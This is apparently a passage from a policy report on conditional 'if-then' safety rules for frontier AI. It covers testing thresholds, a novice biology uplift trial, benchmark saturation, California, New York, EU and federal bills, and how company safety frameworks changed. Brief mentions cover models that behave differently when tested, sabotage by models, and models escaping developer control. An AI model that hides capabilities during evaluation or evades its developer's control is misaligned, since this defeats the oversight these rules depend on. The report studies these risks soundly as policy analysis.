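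### From "it can" to "we cannot rule it out"

In 2025, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to their models because their tests, in the words of Bengio and colleagues, "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies had not established that the models could do this, which is what a capability threshold seems to require.

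If a rule takes effect only when somebody demonstrates that a model has a capability, the developer carries on as before when the tests are inconclusive. Inconclusive tests bring the safeguards into force if the rule instead applies unless somebody shows that the model lacks the capability. Since most scores near a threshold are ambiguous, the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the threshold.

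The burden of proof also affects a developer's incentive to test thoroughly. If safeguards are required only after someone proves the danger, more thorough testing can only leave the developer worse off, whereas a developer that has to prove the danger is absent may avoid the safeguards by testing more thoroughly.

The costs of the two errors support the second rule. Let *q* be the probability, after testing, that a model has the capability, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. If the developer adds safeguards, it wastes *F* when the model lacks the capability, so the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*F*. If it doesn't, the expected loss is *qM*. Safeguards are therefore cheaper when *q* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a false alarm costs $100 million and a miss costs $5 billion, this threshold is about 2 percent, so the developer should add safeguards unless it is about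 98 percent sure that the model lacks the capability. If a miss costs only $500 million, the threshold rises to about 17 percent.

This calculation supports requiring strong proof, but not certainty, which Karnofsky thought was probably unattainable. If "cannot rule out" meant any doubt at all, every capable new model would trigger the safeguards. The rule would no longer be conditional, and skeptics would lose their reason to accept it. A workable rule therefore has to state how confident the developer must be, which the phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't do.

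Some tests cannot support such a conclusion, however the developer words it. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk for security specialists, METR's policy director Painter (2025) called the usual case for releasing a model an "inability argument", meaning that the model is safe because it cannot yet do the dangerous thing. Painter distinguished two exercises that developers' public reports tend to blur. In one, the developer explores what the model can do and publishes the results. In the other, it gives the model harder and harder tasks until the model starts to fail, which puts an upper limit on its ability. Only the second supports an inability argument. If a model passes every task, the developer doesn't know how far the model's ability extends beyond the test.

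### A direct test with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of laboratory study that Karnofsky considered too slow for routine use. It is the largest randomized trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

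The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. Other measures modestly favored the AI group, whose members got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added after the fact, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that participants with AI had about 1.4 times the success rate of those without it on a typical task. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62.

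The trial was too small to show that the models gave no meaningful help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records expected 12 and 27 percent. With so few successes in either group, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance would have required roughly 300 people per group, four times as many as took part.

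The result is also ambiguous when compared with the 10 percent figure in Karnofsky's example. Four successes among 77 people give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 percent. The comparison is also rough. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier than a real attempt, but they had at most 156 hours, while Karnofsky's hypothetical attacker has six months.

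The study was also weak on elicitation, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst case. The results do suggest that ordinary novices got modest help at most from the models of mid-2025, and so that some of that year's safeguards may have been responses to false alarms. But a company that had seen these results before release could not have ruled out a doubling of novices' success, so it would still have had to apply the safeguards under the burden of proof that the companies had adopted.

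Cheaper tests gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Their scores with AI often approached or exceeded those of human experts. A developer that relied on this kind of test would see a threefold improvement and might well declare the threshold crossed. Both studies can be right, because better answers help little if the main obstacle is skill with one's hands. But the developer's conclusion can depend heavily on which substitute it picks.

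Direct evidence also arrives late. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. By then Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4.1, the newest of its models in the trial, to Opus 4.6. Researchers can use studies like this to check whether quicker tests work, but the studies take too long to be useful for deciding whether a particular model is ready for release.

### What weakens the tests in 2026

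An inability argument needs tasks that the model fails, and these are running out. A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer show how much better one model is than another. Painter anticipated this problem in early 2025. METR had spent months designing research tasks that would take a specialist eight hours, and models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours.

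METR's time horizons show how a measurement becomes less reliable near the top of its scale. The task collection that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or longer. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on this collection, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a rule had set its trigger at 24 hours, METR could not have told whether the model was well short of it or far past it. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in the subtitle of *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's famous chart might soon be obsolete. By May METR was marking all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

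Evaluators can respond by writing harder tasks, as METR has done. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly improving at abilities relevant to AI research. According to the full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Much of the difficulty is in measuring work whose quality no program can check, such as choosing a research direction. This matters for triggers because automated AI research, one of the capabilities on Karnofsky's list, depends heavily on such work.

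METR tested models' research ability by having them design new AI evaluations, which its researchers graded. The results leave much room for interpretation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A company could cite the first finding to argue that its model was under a research threshold, and a critic could cite the second to dispute that. Matt Putz, one of the METR report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

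Even where a program can check the answers, the difficulty of the tasks is uncertain. METR measures difficulty by how long skilled people take to finish a task, but people vary, some fail, and for many of the longest tasks METR has only an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to test the effect of this uncertainty. The speed of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value behind a measured 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28. This is a bigger problem for a trigger set at a fixed time horizon than for a forecast that relies mainly on the trend.

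High scores may also exaggerate practical ability. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to check. Scores may understate ability too. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Finally, a correct result may become outdated. A developer tests one version of a model with particular tools and a particular computing budget, all of which can change after release. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come after a model's initial training, partly from extra computation during use, which also undermines compute thresholds. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 10 percent of attempts. If a user can run 20 independent attempts and recognize a correct answer,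 the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, with no change to the model. A test that allowed one attempt would have missed most of that ability. Developers therefore need to test again when tools or budgets change, and if a model's weights are public, people who will never run the test may improve it.

AI that automates AI research would make this worse. Painter argues that once a model can improve AI systems, including itself, its developer can no longer be confident about the limits of its other abilities, because the system may have changed since last month's biology test. He suggests preparing for a time when developers can't argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. The triggers might then be how people use a model or reports of incidents, and developers would have to justify releasing it with evidence that the safeguards work.

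## What a trigger sets off, and how much of it is automatic

Suppose a model passes a biology test that its developer expected it to fail. A rule might require the developer to send the government a report or to stop training, and that duty might begin at once or only after an official decides to impose it. Anyone who drafts a conditional rule has to choose both the consequence and whether it is automatic. So far, lawmakers have mostly made light consequences automatic and left heavy ones to someone's discretion.

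### The ladder of consequences

The lightest consequence is more reporting. The developer publishes its test results or tells an agency about incidents, but keeps selling the model. Outside testing is more intrusive, because outsiders get access to the model and to the company's records. Stronger security protects the weights from theft but takes a long time to build. Limits on use keep some people or some requests away from the model. For example, only vetted laboratories might get unfiltered answers about viruses. The two heaviest consequences are blocking the model's release and halting the training that would make it more capable.

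Each step generally costs the developer more than the one before, but a costlier step isn't always safer. Blocking a release does little about theft, or about a model that evades its developer's control, because the model is still on the company's servers. Those dangers require better security or a halt. If the worry is what outside users might ask the model, limits on use may be enough. Timing also matters, because no one can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights.

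Mistakes also do more harm when the response is stricter. A needless report takes some staff time, but a developer that halts training needlessly may lose its customers to a rival. Lawmakers are therefore more willing to let a crude trigger require a report than to let it stop a company's main product.

### Three degrees of automaticity

The most automatic duties apply as soon as a measurement passes a set threshold. A company that trains a model with more computation than the EU's threshold takes on extra duties before anyone has examined the model. There is no decision to wait for or lobby against, and the company can anticipate the duties when it budgets the training run. But the duties also apply to harmless models above the threshold, which is why the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving* (2026) warns against defining "frontier" too broadly.

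Other duties apply only after a developer, an outside assessor or an agency makes a finding. Karnofsky's example commitment works this way. The finding should be more accurate because someone examines the actual model, but it takes longer and depends on who does the examining. A developer has a conflict of interest, and an agency may not have the staff to test the model in time.

A rule of this kind therefore needs a default for the period before anyone has made a finding. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed federal framework on this point. The proposal would require a test by CAISI, the US government's center for evaluating AI models, before a developer releases a frontier model. But CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. If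 developers had to wait instead, a short-staffed agency would delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

The least automatic arrangement lets an official or a court decide whether to impose restrictions. Either can respond to dangers that the drafters didn't foresee, hear the developer's side and restrict only what needs restricting. But an official may never use this power, or may use it to punish a company that has fallen out of favor.

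Discretion also weakens the compromise that makes if-then commitments attractive. In the earlier calculation, a person who puts the chance of the trigger at *p* expects the rule to cost *c* + *pS*, where *c* is the cost of testing and *S* the cost of the safeguards. If an official decides whether to act once the trigger is met, the expected cost becomes *c* + *pdS*, where *d* is the chance that the official acts. Someone who puts *p* at 60 percent and *d* at one third sees only a 20 percent chance that the safeguards will take effect, and so has much less reason to give up a demand for unconditional limits.

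### The state laws

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at advanced AI, according to *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025). Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, called this threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. The heavier duties apply to covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it.

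SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, would have triggered stricter requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It called for annual outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. SB 53 requires no such audits, allows 15 days for incident reports, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a model with a computing cost of $500 million, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53.

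SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and the state can fine the developer for not following that framework. This makes a voluntary if-then commitment enforceable. But the developer chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides what should follow. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So if a model crosses a threshold, the developer could raise the threshold and explain why afterward.

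Supporters of SB 53 see its light requirements as deliberate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, considers mandatory transparency the right way to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives government bodies the means to check their claims, and that the resulting evidence is supposed to inform later policy. On this view, SB 53 is meant to prepare for binding triggers rather than set them.

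New York came closer to imposing a heavier consequence. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws as now largely identical in scope. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

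Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* says California's law inspired it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which also counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

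### The European Union

The EU's AI Act attaches stronger consequences to its trigger. Once a model passes the compute threshold, its provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. It also has to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply without any finding that the model is dangerous. The Commission can also choose to demand that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

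Even the reporting duty is open to interpretation, because the Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, the finished products, not for the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that relying on that wording alone could defeat the duty's purpose, which is to give regulators information that only the companies have.

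Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to define risk tiers by what a model can do and to say in advance what would make the risk acceptable. It may go ahead with development or release only if it judges that the risk meets that standard. Among the rules now in force, this is the closest to Karnofsky's commitment, because finding that a model has a certain capability can oblige the company to hold it back. The company still writes the tiers and makes the first judgment, as it does in California, but the Commission can disagree and has the power to act. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

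### The FRONTIER Act

The main US federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which is H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. Any such developer has to publish a report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Further duties depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

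- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. It has to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it did so. It also sends the government regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. It must also retain an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

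The sponsors present the tiers as a way to spare startups. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for tying its coverage to substantial spending on AI research and development.

But the bill requires both high revenue and high spending, which leaves a gap. Suppose a laboratory has spent $8 billion on a model better than anything on the market, uses it only internally, and neither it nor any affiliate has revenue. It isn't even a "large" developer, so it doesn't need a framework or an audit, and it doesn't have to publish a report until it releases the model. It would have to report incidents, but outsiders might not learn enough from those reports to ask about anything else. Meanwhile, a company with large sales and an unremarkable model has to pay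 for continual assessment.

The problem with the compute threshold is that the bill lets the official in charge, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise it but not lower it. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in the efficiency of training methods when updating the threshold, and such advances are a reason to lower it.

At the top tier, assessors take models' capabilities into account. They report at least every six months, and more often if they think the risks are changing quickly. If new capabilities make an earlier favorable assessment invalid, the assessor has seven days to report this to the government and the developer. The developer then has a week to say how it will respond, and the assessor has another week to say whether the response is adequate. The bill provides fines for failing to retain an assessor, give it access or answer its reports,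 but it sets no specific fine for failing to follow its recommendations. Later regulations might add one. They could also include firm capability thresholds, because the Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

The standard that assessors apply may not tighten as models improve, either. The FRONTIER Act treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A more capable model may be more dangerous, but it may also lead to better medicines or large profits for its users. An assessor could therefore accept more risk from it, which a fixed ceiling on risk would not allow.

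### Which rules tighten as models improve

The other federal text is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. *Politico* published it on October 16, 2026. The bill would require outside evaluation of frontier developers and let a federal court block a model in an emergency.

| Rule and status | What brings duties into force | What follows | Who can stop a model | Highest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
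| SB 53, California; in force | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, disclosure, incident reports | The developer, under its own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, and SB 315, Illinois; enacted | Much as in California | Frameworks, disclosure, incident reports | The developer, under its own framework | New York: $1 million, then $3 million |
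| EU AI Act and code; in force | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | The developer under the code; the Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act; introduced | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending | Disclosure, then frameworks and audits, then outside assessment | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an emergency order |
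| Anthropic's draft; not introduced | Imminent risk of catastrophe, for blocking | Outside evaluation, security rules, court order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Anthropic's earlier proposal: fines tied to worldwide revenue |

None of these texts names a specific capability that automatically triggers a heavier duty. Compute is the nearest automatic substitute, but each compute threshold adds duties only once, so a model trained with 10^28 operations brings no more duties than one just above 10^26. In the American rules, the next increase depends on the company's size, and in the two federal texts the power to stop a model can be used only in an emergency. Company size and model capability tend to rise together, because the best models are expensive to train and sell well. Even so, a company's duties may stay the same as its models go from helping a biologist to replacing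 one.

The EU code comes closest to tightening as models become more capable, though the developer decides whether a model has reached a set capability. Developer frameworks in the US can do the same if the developer writes strict thresholds and doesn't change them.

The penalties also differ more than the duties do. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million. A single violation that lasted a year could cost the company up to $365 million under the FRONTIER Act. In California the cap would be $1 million, far less than the company would lose by missing a quarter's sales.

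### Emergency orders and the court showing

The two federal texts define a catastrophe in nearly the same way, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They differ mainly in who has to be convinced and when.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce may issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that a catastrophic risk is present or impending. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can cover all or part of training, release or internal use, so the Secretary could, for example, cut off anonymous users but leave hospitals connected. It can also apply only while specified safeguards are missing, which would make the order itself an if-then rule. Normally the developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait.

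A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Commerce Department itself conducts, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order can then last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose six weeks of sales before any court considered its case. A judge may set aside the final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

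A series of findings leads up to this power. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to act on the referral. The bill also makes its procedure the only way the federal government can restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects companies from improvised orders, but it also prevents any other federal official from stepping in on that ground if the Secretary declines to act.

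Anthropic's draft bill would require a court order before a restriction takes effect. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, as under the FRONTIER Act. The department would then have to petition a federal court and prove its own case. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

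Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm from not acting against the model. He also argued that the draft would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, but Hashim found no similar bar on suspending models in it.

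Other critics objected that, under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that evaluators would compete to sell the cheapest and least troublesome audit. The department also could not define what counts as a safe model, so stricter rules would have to come from Congress. Hashim does say that the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

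The draft surprised critics partly because Anthropic had asked for more earlier in the year, in a policy framework that its *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported on. The framework called for independent evaluation and regular risk reports. It would also tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue and increase them for repeat violations (Quartz, 2026).

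Anthropic defended the draft. In TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a spokesperson described its contents as sensible policies for Congress to act on. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a fuller answer, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said the draft put the framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wants. Cimino argued that because the power to halt a model is substantial, courts should apply a standard high enough to guard against abuse but not so high that nobody ever uses the power. Cimino compared the procedure with urgent action on workplace or chemical hazards. The damage threshold came from California law, and Cimino thought it was probably time to reconsider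 it. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the section on state law, which it called "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that workplace and chemical hazards involve ordinary harms, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz pointed out that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary restraining order before the other side has been heard, and concluded that it should stop the model first and argue afterward. Mowshowitz added that the government had already done this to Anthropic's Fable 5, without a proper procedure and with lasting damage to trust in American technology. That episode gives some support to both sides, since it shows why officials want the power to act fast and why a company whose model has been stopped would want a judge involved.

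The costs of error help in comparing the two procedures. As calculated earlier, safeguards are worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the floor for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, would lose about $205 million in sales if an order stopped all its business for 45 days. Against a harm of $1 billion, the order is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 17 percent, so a court that waits until danger is more likely than not would act too late.

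For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same stop would cost about $6.2 billion. The threshold rises to 86 percent for a harm of $1 billion but is only about 6 percent for a harm of $100 billion. Lost sales are a rough measure of the cost, and the figures leave out lost lives. Still, the figures suggest that a quick stop makes sense for the largest dangers and that it should cover as little of the company's business as possible. They do not justify waiting six weeks for a judge. A provisional order could take effect at once and still go before a court within days.

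Neither text is law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Anthropic's position has also moved since its draft leaked. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely. A law setting such a limit would have to define the capability it was meant to prevent, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor the October draft does. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

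## How company commitments fared when their triggers came near

While Congress debates, companies' own safety frameworks are the closest thing to a trial of if-then commitments. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Three of the best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Since early 2025, models have come close enough to some of the frameworks' thresholds to test what companies do when their commitments become burdensome.

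### Triggers that brought in safeguards

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to move to ASL-3 if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The fixed baseline for comparison was what those people could do with funding, up to a year and the online resources of 2023. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

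Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but warned that its next models might. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then began building those safeguards before any model required them. When it launched Claude Opus 4 that May, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it applied ASL-3 anyway. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2 and reported no delay to either model.

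Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the new safeguards. To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers as they pass and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It also offered rewards to people who found ways around them. To protect the weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorize access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The limit gives the security team time to notice a theft because the weights are such large files. If they took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days.

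In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credits the policy with much of this. He believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without it, because the classifiers needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership got them to cooperate. This is an insider's judgment, though he is less positive about the security controls. He worries that the emphasis on protecting model weights drew effort away from duller improvements that would have guarded against more kinds of attack. He is also unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the work.

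OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which its Preparedness Framework defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but it launched the product with safeguards in place. These included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring for dangerous biology, and action against users who break the rules. Coulton (2025) reported in a brief item for Bloomberg Government that by December the company was taking the same approach to hacking, planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk.

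In both cases the trigger worked as intended, and the company added costly safeguards even though the evidence was ambiguous. But the safeguards were ready in time, so these cases don't show whether either company would have held back a finished model without them.

### Standards that moved as the models approached

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025, about a week before the company activated ASL-3. According to Anthropic, it made one minor revision, which narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. That group includes any employee who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

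Karnofsky writes that people had disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop such employees, and that stopping them would have been an unrealistic goal in the time available. He may well be right about that, but Anthropic chose the easier interpretation only days before it had to meet the standard.

Anthropic also missed an earlier deadline. In 2023 it committed to writing its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. Version 2.2 of the policy listed capabilities that would call for ASL-4, such as substantially helping a state weapons program, but left most details of the safeguards to a future update. The new deadline was when Anthropic trained or deployed a model with those capabilities.

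Models next approached the threshold for automated AI research. Version 2.2 set a lower level, AI R&D-4, at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to document a case that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

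Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped AI R&D-4. The remaining research threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 2.2, Anthropic had estimated that pace as a 35-fold yearly increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computation with better methods. Two years of progress in one therefore means a factor of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000. Version 3.0 adds a category for AI systems that could carry out high-stakes sabotage, which probably applies earlier, but there Anthropic promises only to report on the risk. It recommends that the industry as a whole make a strong safety argument, and it expects, but does not guarantee, that it can make one itself.

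### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's original wording was fairly plain. In 2023 the company explained that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In it, the company wrote that "we will pause training" if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not in place. For a model already in use, the company would first try interim measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if it could not secure them.

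A footnote qualified all of this. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. According to GovAI, this exception was broader than the one in the 2023 policy, which applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy introduced the broader exception in October 2024.

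Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists the safeguards the company thinks the whole industry needs at each threshold, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security against theft by state-backed hackers is now on that list. The policy separately sets out what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, including keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

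Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will have it imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if some competitors with such a model are careful and one is not.

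Anthropic therefore withdrew its general promise to pause before reaching the levels at which it expected the promise to hurt. It didn't break off a pause or refuse one that was due. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its policy clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8.

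The other two companies had already made their safeguards depend on what their rivals did. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The first version, from December 2023, had simply barred OpenAI from deploying a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described some of its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May, in a separate document on compliance with the new laws, that its framework is still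 the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' case

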